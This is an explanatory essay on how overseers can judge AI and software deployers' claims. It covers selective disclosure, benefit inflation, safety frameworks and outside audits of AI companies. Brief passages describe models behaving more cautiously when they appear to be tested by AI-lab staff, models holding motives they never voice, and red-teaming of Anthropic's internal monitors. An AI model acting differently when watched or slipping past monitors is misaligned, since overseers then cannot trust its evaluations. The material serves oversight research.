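The four-grade example has two possible outcomes if every vendor has a result and disclosing it is as bad for a vendor as the network lowering its estimate of the vendor's tool by 6 lives. If the network assumes that a silent vendor's tool saves 0 lives, a vendor whose tool saves 10 will disclose, because 10 minus 6 is more than 0. Only the worst vendor stays silent, so the network's assumption is correct. If the network instead assumes that a silent vendor's tool saves 5 lives, the vendor whose tool saves 10 will stay silent, because 5 is more than 4. The silent vendors' tools then save 10 or 0 lives, which average 5, so this assumption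 is also correct.

Bertomeu and colleagues show more generally that a positive cost doesn't always prevent full disclosure, and that the same circumstances can support more than one outcome. In the example, the network would do better to start by treating silence as a result of 0. If vendors know it will do this, the vendor with a result of 10 has to disclose it.

Bertomeu and colleagues also combine the two failures by giving each sender a disclosure cost that only the sender knows. In this model, Dye's untested vendor has an infinite cost, and Verrecchia's vendors all have the same cost. When they fitted the model to company managers' earnings forecasts, they found many disclosures of bad news, which the older models rule out. So a deployer that has admitted something unflattering may still be hiding something else.

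Disclosure has real drawbacks for AI developers. If they publish the questions from a test of biological knowledge, future models may train on them, which would make the test useless. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared developers' reports with STREAM, a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, and found that reporting practices varied considerably. The paper suggests that developers share sensitive details with an independent third party. But those drawbacks are a poor excuse for omitting some other details, such as the number of questions or how human experts scored, which developers could supply with little effort by summarising the paper that introduced the test.

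### When nobody can check the claim

In all of these cases the network can check whatever the vendor shows it. If it has only the vendor's word, economists call the communication cheap talk. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that an informed sender whose interests differ from the receiver's will reveal only which range the truth lies in. Under some further assumptions, the receiver gains more from cheap talk when the two parties' interests are closer.

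Suppose the tool could save anywhere from 0 to 40 lives a year, with every number equally likely. The network wants to set a budget that fits the true number, and the vendor wants one that would fit a tool saving four more lives a year. If the network believed the vendor's exact figures, a vendor whose tool saves 20 lives would claim 24, so the network can't believe them.

Vendors can still report truthfully with two vague words if "low" means fewer than 12 lives saved and "high" means more. The network then expects 6 lives when it hears "low" and 26 when it hears "high". A vendor whose tool saves 10 would like the network to believe it saves 14. The "low" estimate is 8 below that and the "high" estimate is 12 above it, so the vendor truthfully says "low". With this difference in interests, some vendors would have reason to misreport under any scheme with three or more ranges. If vendors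 wanted a budget for 10 extra lives instead of four, the same would be true even with two ranges.

Most vendors simply want the largest budget they can get. They would all say "high", and the word would carry no information.

Anthropic rates catastrophic risk in coarse terms such as "very low" and "low", as this theory predicts. These ratings aren't pure cheap talk, because the company also publishes test results and describes its safeguards. But a reader who can't check the evidence behind a rating has to ask how much the company's idea of acceptable risk differs from the public's.

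Real claims usually fall between verifiable disclosure and cheap talk, which Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places at the ends of a continuum. In between, a sender can lie but faces a penalty for it. A contract that let the network reclaim its money if the tool underperformed would make exaggeration costly, as long as someone could measure the tool's performance.

### How people read silence in experiments

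Unravelling also requires the overseer to be sceptical enough, and people in laboratory experiments often aren't. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a simple game in which senders could disclose or withhold private information before receivers acted. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. The amount they withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to react, and they were right on average. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were too trusting about what senders hadn't disclosed.

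A little trust can stop unravelling. In the example with four grades and no disclosure costs, suppose the network generously assumes that a silent vendor's tool saves 12 lives. Vendors with results of 10 or 0 will stay silent, and the network will overestimate their tools by 7 lives on average. The vendors need only guess correctly that the network is generous, as the senders in the experiment did.

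The finding about feedback is worrying for overseers. A hospital that buys a useless tool may never find out what the unreported tests showed, so it has little chance to learn. A medicines regulator sees many applications and can demand the underlying data, so its staff might become more sceptical than the experiment's participants, though the experiment doesn't show by how much.

Evidence from real markets also suggests that unravelling is often incomplete. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research showing that makers of healthier foods tend to publish nutritional information voluntarily while makers of less healthy foods often don't, and that mandatory labels changed what people bought.

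Their own experiment tested how people choose between AI systems of uneven quality. Participants worked on three kinds of task, including spotting fake hotel reviews, over ten rounds, and could delegate each decision to one of ten systems. Some participants saw no information about the systems, and others saw an accuracy score. Another group, which faced a high share of bad systems, saw both an accuracy score and a data quality score, a proxy for how well a system would handle new cases.

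Participants who were told nothing about the systems used AI too little when bad systems were rare and too much when they were common. Seeing the accuracy score alone improved participants' choices enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems. But those who saw all the information were still too cautious. They delegated only about 58% of their decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and did around 20% worse than if they had delegated everything.

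The researchers, rather than self-interested sellers, decided what participants saw, so the experiment tests how well people use information. It provides little evidence about whether a seller's selection of information would mislead them. It does show that a hospital board might refuse a good tool even with full disclosure.

### Showing the best of several tests

Selection can mislead even when every published number is correct. Suppose the triage tool has no effect on deaths, and the vendor runs five separate pilots. Each has a 5% chance of showing an improvement by luck, which is its false-positive rate. The chance that a pilot correctly shows no improvement is 0.95, so the chance that at least one of the five looks favourable is

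*1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23*

A vendor with a useless tool therefore has a 23% chance of getting a favorable result to show the network. With 14 pilots, the chance is just over 50%.

How much the network should believe depends on what it knows about the other pilots. Suppose that 30% of tools like this one work, and that a pilot of a working tool has an 80% chance of a favourable result. The network sees one favourable pilot:

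| What the network knows about the pilots | Probability that the tool works |
|---|---|
| The vendor ran only this one | 87% |
| The vendor ran five and could show only one | 65% |
| The vendor ran five, and the other four were unfavourable | 1% |

In the last row, one success in five is strong evidence against the tool, because a working tool would succeed in four out of five on average. The network has seen the same document, with the same accurate numbers, in all three cases.

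The middle row applies if the network has time to read only one report. Milgrom analysed a similar case, in which a buyer can take in only some of the seller's results. The seller shows the most favourable ones, so the buyer should assume the rest are no better than the worst of those shown. If the network could read all five reports and the vendor still sent only one, the network should suspect that the other four were unfavourable and use the bottom row.

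To correct for selection, the network has to know how many pilots the vendor started, including any it abandoned, and how many outcomes it compared in each. A pilot that measured deaths, waiting times, readmissions and transfers to intensive care had four chances to show an improvement by luck. The network needs the false-positive rate, the chance that a working tool would pass, and some idea of how often such tools work. It should also ask whether the pilots were independent, since two that used the same patient records could both show the same chance improvement.

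The number of pilots is the hardest of these to find out, because the vendor may be the only one who knows it. If the network knew there were five, it could require a false-positive rate of 1% for each. The chance of at least one lucky result would then be about 5%, as in a single ordinary pilot. Without the number, the network can't tell how strict to be. One way to establish the number is to register trials publicly before they begin.

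### Designing the test

A vendor that reports every test it runs, in full, can still influence the decision by choosing which tests to run. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) explains this with the example of a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible and a judge who wants to be right.

Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty. The judge convicts if she thinks guilt is at least as likely as innocence, so without any evidence she acquits everyone. A perfect investigation would lead her to convict only the 30 who are guilty. The prosecutor designs an investigation that implicates all 30 guilty defendants and also 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Half of the 60 people it implicates are guilty, which just meets the judge's threshold, so she convicts all 60.

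The prosecutor hasn't lied or hidden anything, because he has to report the full outcome and the judge knows exactly how he designed the investigation. She convicts because the evidence makes that a reasonable choice. The prosecutor gains by mixing as many innocent people with the guilty as she will tolerate. Evidence that made her more than 50% sure wouldn't help him, since she would convict anyway.

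The investigation also doesn't help the judge decide more cases correctly. Without it, she could acquit everybody and be right about the 70 innocent defendants. With it, she is right about the 40 she acquits and 30 of the 60 she convicts, which is also 70.

The triage vendor can do the same. Suppose 30 of every 100 tools work, and the network approves any tool that it considers at least 50% likely to work. Vendors design a pilot that all 30 working tools pass, along with 30 of the 70 useless ones. They might let useless tools pass by using a short follow-up or a generous rule for deciding which deaths the tool prevented. A tool that passes is then 50% likely to work, so the network approves all 60, including the 30 useless ones.

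A stricter network would get better evidence. If it approved only tools it was at least 90% sure worked, vendors could get only about 3 useless tools approved along with the 30 that work. Rudner argued that worse mistakes call for stronger evidence, and here a demanding standard also changes the tests vendors choose to run. But the network has to stick to its standard, because if vendors expect it to settle for 50%, they will go back to the lenient pilot.

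Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the sender can't distort or conceal a result once it exists. They show that the outcome would be the same if the sender could conceal results, as long as the receiver knew which test the sender had run and could verify whatever the sender disclosed. Unravelling would lead the sender to disclose the results, but it wouldn't improve the test. One of their real examples is tobacco companies that commission outside studies of smoking. The companies can limit how precise the studies are, even if suppressing the results would be difficult.

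Real deployers have less control than the prosecutor, since nobody can tune a pilot to pass exactly 30 of 70 useless tools. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the sender gains at least as much in their model as in any other form of communication between the same two parties, so 60% is the most the prosecutor could achieve.

AI developers design many of their own tests, and small choices can change the result. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* notes that scores depend on how evaluators word their prompts, what software they build around the model, how they sample its answers and how much computing power they give it. When a developer tests whether a model could help somebody make a weapon, a low score is reassuring, but a half-hearted attempt to bring out the model's abilities makes a low score more likely.

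An overseer who sees only a low score can't tell whether the model is weak or the test is. The judge was better off because she knew how the prosecutor had designed the investigation. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* recommends that developers report as many of these details as they safely can, which would put the overseer in roughly the judge's position. To do better than the judge, the overseer needs some say in how the test is designed.

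Recent papers have begun to apply this kind of theory to AI, though to somewhat different problems. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (2026) uses Bayesian persuasion with the AI system as the sender, and examines how much a human user can still gain when a misaligned system chooses what to tell them. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) is closer to the overseer's problem. It suggests that its simulator could be used to model rules that force developers to reveal internal test results, and audits that check whether developers keep their safety commitments. The paper hasn't run either simulation, so a regulator can't yet use them to predict how developers would respond.

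### What published safety frameworks let outsiders verify

Many AI companies publish a safety framework, such as Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, that explains how they will identify and limit catastrophic risks. A precise framework would greatly help an overseer by showing which tests the company had to run and which results should have made it stop.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 of these frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers concluded that vague commitments made it difficult to predict companies' decisions or tell whether companies had kept the commitments.

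All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Most companies also used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development. Even with complete access to such a company's test results, an outsider couldn't show that it had broken its promise. The frameworks are therefore close to nonbinding, unverifiable claims, even though they are formal public documents.

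The scores have limits. The researchers all worked at SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI companies' risk management, and they took their criteria from a framework that one of them had helped to write. They scored whether a commitment was present in the document, not whether it was a good one or whether the company followed it, so a careful company with a short document would score badly. Anthropic has also revised its policy since the scoring.

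But even someone who doubts the criteria can learn from comparing companies. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. On governance, which includes who makes decisions and who audits them, it would score 75%, against a median of 20%. A company can't easily claim that a specific commitment is impossible if a competitor has already made it, and an overseer can reasonably ask why the company hasn't.

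Comparing a company's own documents may also help, although documents can agree with each other and still be vague. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) argues that selective disclosure is harder to sustain if a developer's model card, which describes the model, has to agree with its usage policy and licence. The paper also warns of "safetywashing", where a company discloses information or meets formal metrics that do little for safety.

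Stelling and colleagues note that California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, though what counts as a violation is still unclear. A company can clearly break a promise to pause at a specified test score, but probably not a promise to act "as appropriate." Unless regulators also set a minimum for what a framework must contain, the fines give companies a reason to promise less.

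## Why predicted benefits tend to exceed real ones

Benefit inflation is a systematic tendency for predicted or reported benefits to exceed real ones. It can occur even when a deployer publishes every test it has run. It is a particular problem for overseers, who usually have to decide before any benefits exist and so can weigh only a forecast against the risks.

Predicted benefits tend to exceed real ones for at least four reasons. Forecasters may be sincerely too optimistic, or they may exaggerate to win approval. Decision-makers may favour the proposals whose forecasts happen to be too high. And people may measure something that ought to lead to a benefit, such as how accurately software ranks patients, without checking whether the benefit follows.

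### Forecasts for roads and railways

AI companies seldom publish numerical forecasts of their benefits, so the best long record of such forecasts comes from public works. *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (Flyvbjerg and Bester, 2021) covers 2,062 projects in 104 countries from 1927 to 2013. For 786 of them, it compares the benefit planners forecast when they decided to build with the actual benefit, usually in the first year. For a railway, the benefit was the number of passengers.

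| Type of project | Projects with benefit data | Average actual benefit, as a share of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Bus rapid transit | 4 | 42% |
| Rail | 74 | 66% |
| Tunnels | 23 | 81% |
| Dams | 84 | 89% |
| Power plants | 23 | 94% |
| Bridges | 26 | 96% |
| Roads | 532 | 96% |
| Buildings | 20 | 99% |

On average, no type of project delivered more benefits than forecast, but the shortfalls varied greatly by type. The weighted average across all projects was 94% of the forecast benefits, which Flyvbjerg and Bester acknowledge is arguably surprisingly good for an economic prediction. An overseer who applied that average to every type of project would trust rail forecasts far too much.

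Planners also underestimated costs. The average railway cost 40% more than they expected and carried 34% fewer passengers, so the benefit-to-cost ratio they predicted was about 2.1 times the real one (1.40 divided by 0.66).

Flyvbjerg and Bester's data don't support their conclusion that cost-benefit analysis done before a project is so misleading that it is "worse than worthless". The data show that projects did worse than their planners expected, but such projects can still be worth building. A railway expected to return $3 for every $1 spent would still return about $1.40 after that correction.

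First-year traffic is also a rough measure of a project's benefits over decades, although projects that start below their forecasts rarely seem to catch up. More than five years after the Channel Tunnel opened, its trains carried 45% of the passengers that planners had forecast for the opening year.

### Optimism and exaggeration

The chief executive of a large infrastructure company told Flyvbjerg and Bester that a high-speed rail line had gone over budget because of delays, unexpected geology and inflation. They replied that all three are common in such projects. The company's mistake was to assume, without good reason, that this line would avoid them.

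People can be too optimistic even when they have no product to sell and have just done the work themselves. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial for METR in which 16 programmers completed 246 tasks on software projects where they had an average of five years' experience. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or prohibit the use of AI.

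The programmers predicted beforehand that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that the reduction had been 20%. In fact, they took 19% longer with AI.

The trial ran from February to June 2025, and programmers mostly used a code editor called Cursor Pro with the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, so the slowdown it found describes older tools. The gap between what the programmers believed and what the researchers measured is still a reason for caution about customer surveys. If the triage vendor reports that nurses at its test hospitals feel faster, the network has learned little about their actual speed.

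Some forecasters exaggerate deliberately. Executives misled investors about the cost and completion date of two nuclear reactors at the V.C. Summer plant in South Carolina, and pleaded guilty to fraud. Understating a cost inflates the predicted net benefit just as much as overstating a benefit by the same amount.

Such clear evidence of intent is unusual. Sydney's Lane Cove toll tunnel went bankrupt after drawing less than half the forecast traffic, and the forecast led to a lawsuit. A shortfall that large could come from a lie or from a bad model. An overseer would want to know which, because better methods help an honest forecaster, but a dishonest one will misuse any method unless exaggeration is penalized. Flyvbjerg and Bester recommend both better methods and rewards or penalties based on accuracy.

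### The winner's curse

Benefits can fall short of forecasts even if every forecaster is honest and right on average. In an auction where nobody knows what an item is worth, the highest bidder is often the person who overestimated its value most. Economists call this the winner's curse. *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls* (Eliasson and Fosgerau, 2013) shows that the same thing happens when governments choose projects by their forecasts, because the projects that look best are often those whose benefits were overestimated.

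Suppose the hospital network is choosing among many software tools, which save 10, 20 or 30 lives a year in equal numbers. Each vendor makes an honest forecast that is equally likely to be 10 too low, exactly right or 10 too high. This gives nine equally likely combinations:

| True number of lives saved | Possible forecasts |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0, 10, 20 |
| 20 | 10, 20, 30 |
| 30 | 20, 30, 40 |

The forecasts and the true numbers both average 20. But suppose the network buys only tools with a forecast of at least 30. Three combinations qualify. Their forecasts are 30, 30 and 40, and their true numbers are 20, 30 and 30. The network therefore expects an average of 33.3 lives saved per tool but gets 26.7.

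The disappointment grows as the network becomes stricter:

| Lowest forecast the network accepts | Average forecast | Average lives saved | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 20 | 26.7 | 23.3 | 3.3 |
| 30 | 33.3 | 26.7 | 6.7 |
| 40 | 40 | 30 | 10 |

Eliasson and Fosgerau prove this for a much wider range of cases. Let *X* be the true benefit and *Y* the forecast, and suppose forecasts are unbiased, so that the average of *Y* − *X* over all proposals is zero. If a higher forecast makes approval more likely, then

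*E(Y − X | approved) > 0*

Forecasts for approved proposals are too high on average. A proposal is more likely to pass if its forecast is too high than if it is too low, so errors that cancel out across all proposals don't cancel out among the approved ones.

The table also shows that the forecasts are useful. The stricter network's tools fall further short of their forecasts, but they save more lives. Eliasson and Fosgerau find that this holds in general, and they reject the idea that uncertain forecasts make cost-benefit analysis useless.

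In this example, the network could avoid disappointment by moving every forecast halfway towards the average of 20. Tools with a forecast of 30 save 20 or 30 lives, an average of 25, and the tool with a forecast of 40 saves 30. Halfway is right here because the forecasting errors vary exactly as much as the number of lives the tools save. If the errors were larger, the network should move the forecasts closer to the average.

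This argument weakens the case that planners lie. In earlier work, Flyvbjerg argued that honest mistakes would scatter more evenly around zero, so a persistent shortfall pointed to something else. Eliasson and Fosgerau show that selection can make honest mistakes produce a persistent shortfall, though they accept that there is substantial evidence of deliberate deception. Flyvbjerg and Bester acknowledge that their own data may suffer from this selection because they include only projects that were built. Nobody can tell from the shortfall alone how much of the missing 34% of rail passengers is due to optimism, lies or selection.

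### Measuring something other than the benefit

Many benefits come at the end of a chain of events, and the early steps are easier to measure. If the benefit is curing disease, for example, Anthropic's figure for scientists using its research connections measures an early step.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured several links for software. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, between 2022 and 2026. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. The table shows how much each kind of output grew after developers had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work on their own:

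| Output | Level after adopting AI tools, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 times |

A company selling such a tool could truthfully advertise a seventeenfold increase or a 30% increase.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to bottlenecks. Suppose a team can write four new features a month and review five. If AI triples the writing to 12, the team can release only five, 25% more than before. Their estimates imply that AI's output and human effort are strong complements, meaning more of one is a poor replacement for the other.

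The number of new apps also rose in most of the four app marketplaces the researchers examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of them. Either many of the extra apps were poor, or people need longer to find the good ones. The researchers can't tell which from their data.

The comparison isn't a randomised trial, because developers choose when to adopt a tool. The researchers matched developers on earlier activity and found no sign that the two groups had already been trending differently, but they couldn't observe most software that companies write for their own use. The figures therefore don't establish that AI has little economic value, though they do show that an overseer who measures that value in lines of code could be badly wrong.

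### The Epic sepsis model

Hundreds of US hospitals have already installed a tool much like the one in the triage example. Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, built a model that warns staff which patients are likely to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment works best if it starts early.

Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 76–83% for its sepsis prediction model. AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient with sepsis than to a random patient without it, so a coin toss would score 50%. In 2021, researchers checked the model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays and found an AUC of 63%, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model raised an alert for almost one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis.

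Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong. Epic had defined sepsis differently, identifying cases from billing codes and dating the start of each to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict the cases clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised them. A hospital needs warning of the cases its clinicians would otherwise miss or notice too late.

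A tool's results at one hospital don't establish how well it will perform elsewhere. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the original model produced AUCs from 47%, which is worse than chance, to 83%.

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which each hospital can adjust using its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. Epic had reported AUCs of 83–86%, and the study found 82–92%, so this time outsiders confirmed the developer's figures. Two of the researchers, Andrew Wong and Singh, had also worked on the critical 2021 study, so the team was unlikely to favor Epic.

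The second version still raises many false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13–26% of flagged patients had sepsis, depending on the health system. More than 100 organisations were still using the original model in August 2025.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version at the Mass General Brigham hospitals without showing its scores to staff. Its AUC was 85%, 89% or 94%, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used. Under the definition that gave 89%, the AUC fell to 75% when they counted only predictions made before staff ordered a lactate test, an early sign that staff suspected sepsis. Wong and colleagues found a much smaller fall in a similar check.

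Neither study measured whether the model saves lives. A correct warning helps only if staff act on it and wouldn't have acted just as soon without it. An AUC of 90% is good evidence about the warnings, but a hospital can't calculate from it how many deaths the model would prevent.

### Correcting a forecast with past results

Flyvbjerg and Bester want forecasters to correct for bias with reference class forecasting, a method that grew out of work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. The forecaster chooses a group of similar finished projects, works out how far their results differed from their forecasts, and adjusts the new forecast accordingly. If planners expect a new railway to carry 10 million passengers, and past railways carried on average 66% of the passengers forecast, the corrected forecast is 6.6 million. A cautious planner could instead use the percentage that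 nine out of ten past railways reached.

The forecaster doesn't need to know whether optimism, lying or selection caused the past errors, as long as the same causes affect the new project. Britain and Denmark have made the method mandatory for some public investments.

There is some evidence that the method helps. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, found that the average cost overrun in Britain fell from 38% to 5% after the government introduced it. But a government that adds a third to every budget will report smaller overruns even if it builds the same projects at the same price. This improves its spending plans, but not necessarily its choice of projects. The finding also concerns costs rather than benefits.

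Eliasson and Fosgerau point out that applying the same correction to every project leaves their ranking unchanged. A government that builds the best 100 projects on its list will still build the same 100. Correcting different types of project by different amounts can improve the choice, and the figures for roads and rail suggest that the amounts should differ. A correction also matters for deciding whether to approve a single proposal, because the smaller benefit may no longer outweigh the risk.

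Forecasters can also inflate their claims to offset a correction they expect. If the network cuts every claim by 40%, a vendor that wants credit for preventing 40 deaths can claim 67. The network would do better to track each vendor's past forecasts and make larger cuts to the claims of those who exaggerated more.

For AI, the hardest step is choosing the reference class. The triage tool could be grouped with other triage tools, with all medical software or with past reforms of emergency departments, and the correction might differ for each group. General-purpose models also change so quickly that old results may be misleading. Someone who used METR's 2025 trial to predict the effect of coding tools a year later would have expected them to slow programmers down.

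### Benefits that overseers miss

AI probably sped programmers up in a second study, which METR (2026) began in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers, ten of them from the original trial. With AI, the returning programmers took 18% less time to finish tasks, and the new recruits took 4% less. These results were imprecise, with confidence intervals from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning programmers, and from 15% less to 9% more for the new recruits.

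METR thinks the true gains were probably larger, because the study had a selection problem. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30–50% said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said he avoided tasks that would take AI two hours but him 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction.

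For example, suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI saves one hour on eight of them and eight hours on the other two, so it reduces the total from 100 hours to 76, a saving of 24%. If the programmer keeps those two tasks out of the study, the researchers will find a saving of only 10%.

Programmers had also begun running several AI agents at once, which made it hard to record how long each task took. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the effect of recent models as "material acceleration" but calls this way of measuring it unreliable. Asking programmers for their own estimates would be easier, but the original trial showed that those estimates can be far off.

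Other benefits of AI never appear in the usual statistics. If a free chatbot answers a tax question and saves someone a $200 visit to an accountant, recorded spending falls by $200 even though the person is better off. A program that a shopkeeper writes with AI for her own stockroom is useful to her but never shows up as a software release or in an app store. An overseer who counts only measured benefits will leave these out.

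Overseers can also undervalue benefits by ignoring the harm caused by delay. Since the 1970s, economists have argued about this harm in the case of the 1962 law that made US drug makers prove that their products work. In 1973, Sam Peltzman estimated that the law had more than halved the number of new drugs reaching the market. He argued that patients had lost more from missing those drugs than they had gained by avoiding useless ones. Other researchers noted that many drugs reached British patients years before they reached Americans, a delay that became known as the drug lag.

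Critics replied that the number of new drugs had started to fall before 1962, and that it also fell in other countries, so the law couldn't explain the whole decline. The number of new drugs is also a poor measure of what patients lost, because a minor variation on an existing drug counts as much as a cure.

Even so, Peltzman was right that delay harms people. If the triage tool would save a net 30 lives a year, a two-year review results in 60 more deaths unless it leads to a better decision. Nobody can identify those 60 people, but an inquest may identify a patient who died after the software ranked them too low. Officials who expect blame only for deaths linked to the software have a reason to wait.

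### What an overseer should ask for

To correct the vendor's forecast of 40 prevented deaths without dismissing a real benefit, the network can first ask what the vendor compared the software with. If the vendor counted every heart attack the software spotted, including those a nurse would have spotted just as quickly, the forecast is far too high.

The network should also insist on an outcome that matters to patients, such as deaths within 30 days of a visit, but a change in deaths can be hard to detect. If about 1,000 of the network's emergency patients die each year, chance will typically move the total up or down by about 32, which is enough to hide a net gain of 30. The vendor may need results from many hospitals, or may have to measure something more frequent, such as time to treatment. If it measures time to treatment, it should also provide evidence of how many deaths faster treatment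 prevents in patients like these.

Next, the network needs an estimate from someone whose income doesn't depend on the answer. That person could run the software silently on the network's own patients, as Dutta and colleagues did, and check how often it would have warned staff about a patient they were about to miss. A silent run would reveal a failure like the original sepsis model's before anyone relied on the tool, though it can't show how staff would respond to the warnings.

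If there is no independent estimate, the network should discount the vendor's figure based on how accurate past forecasts were. Suppose earlier tools of this kind prevented 60% as many deaths as their vendors predicted. The vendor's estimate of 40 prevented deaths would become 24. The network shouldn't apply the same discount to the 10 deaths the tool is expected to cause, because a vendor that is too hopeful about benefits is more likely to have understated the harms. The expected net gain is then 14 lives a year instead of 30.

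The network should apply the discount only once, and in place of vague suspicion of the vendor. If the board accepts the corrected figure of 24 deaths prevented and then halves it again to be safe, the tool appears to prevent 12 deaths and cause 10. The board might well refuse the tool because the gain looks so small, and on the corrected figures, 14 more people would die each year as a result.

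## What outside reviewers are shown and what they may publish

An independent reviewer can check a deployer's figures only if the deployer shares the underlying evidence. Readers of the review learn only what the deployer lets the reviewer publish. Between October 2025 and November 2026, Anthropic gave outside reviewers much deeper access, but the public saw a smaller share of the evidence that mattered.

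### Five kinds of access

A statistician reviewing the triage tool could send it invented patients and see how it ranks them. She could also examine the software itself, read the vendor's test reports, question its engineers, or spend three months at a desk in its offices. Reviewers of AI companies have much the same options:

| What the reviewer gets | A claim it can test | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
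| Queries to the model | The model refuses to help people make weapons | Behaviour that changes when the model recognises a test |
| Model internals, such as its weights or unedited reasoning | The model isn't planning something it keeps out of its answers | Motives that the model never puts into words |
| Internal documents | The company ran the tests it describes and got those results | Problems that nobody wrote down |
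| Staff interviews | The people who did the work agree with the published account of it | Anything staff don't know or prefer not to mention |
| Continuous presence | The company follows its own safety rules from day to day | Faults that a reviewer excuses after getting to know the staff |

Anybody can query a model once it is on sale, but it may behave differently for a tester. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an experiment in which Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave models the same tasks while varying who appeared to be asking. The differences were small on average, but the models tended to be more cautious when the person appeared to work at an AI lab. Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said that newer models no longer show this.

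Documents are of limited use without someone to explain them. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than an auditor with none. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," he said. His comparison is exaggerated, since one document can settle whether a test took place, but a reviewer does need help finding that document.

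Reviewers can check some claims only by testing the company's own systems. Anthropic's records can show how many actions its automated monitor flags each week, but not how many it misses. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October, it reported similar results from a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI.

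### The four AI Assurance Levels

Readers of a review need to know how much the reviewers had to take on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show this.

At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mostly about a particular system. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the peak of current practice and recommended it as a minimum for the most capable AI systems. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. The paper recommends AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

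Auditors at AAL-3 and AAL-4 would take still less for granted, and at AAL-4 they could rule out any significant deception by the company. Neither level is feasible yet. For the triage tool, the statistician could rerun the vendor's analysis on files it sends her or on files she chooses herself from its computers. To reach AAL-4, she would also have the harder task of establishing that the vendor doesn't keep another set of files elsewhere.

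Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that review AI companies, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they stand to benefit from demand for audits. They also set standards that their employers don't yet meet. For example, they want every audit finding to list the assumptions it depends on, and to lapse automatically when one of them stops being true.

### METR's reviews from October 2025 to May 2026

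As far as is publicly known, METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments more often than any other outside body. It is a nonprofit funded by donations. It has long declined payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it accepts free use of their models.

The series began with METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning actions by the models themselves that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, an internal team's critique of it, samples of test data, and the evidence behind an earlier decision about the model's autonomy. METR also interviewed key employees and asked whether anyone had blown the whistle about the report. At METR's request, Anthropic completed a checklist of assumptions its argument depended on, but METR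 couldn't publish the completed version.

Anthropic asked METR, which had read the redacted passages, to comment publicly on the redactions. METR found that they were small, that Anthropic had marked each one in the published report, and that they struck a reasonable balance between Anthropic's competitive interests and the need for transparency. But METR thought readers needed to know more about how Anthropic had ruled out a dramatic jump in ability between models. In response, Anthropic added some details and disclosed that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in computing power.

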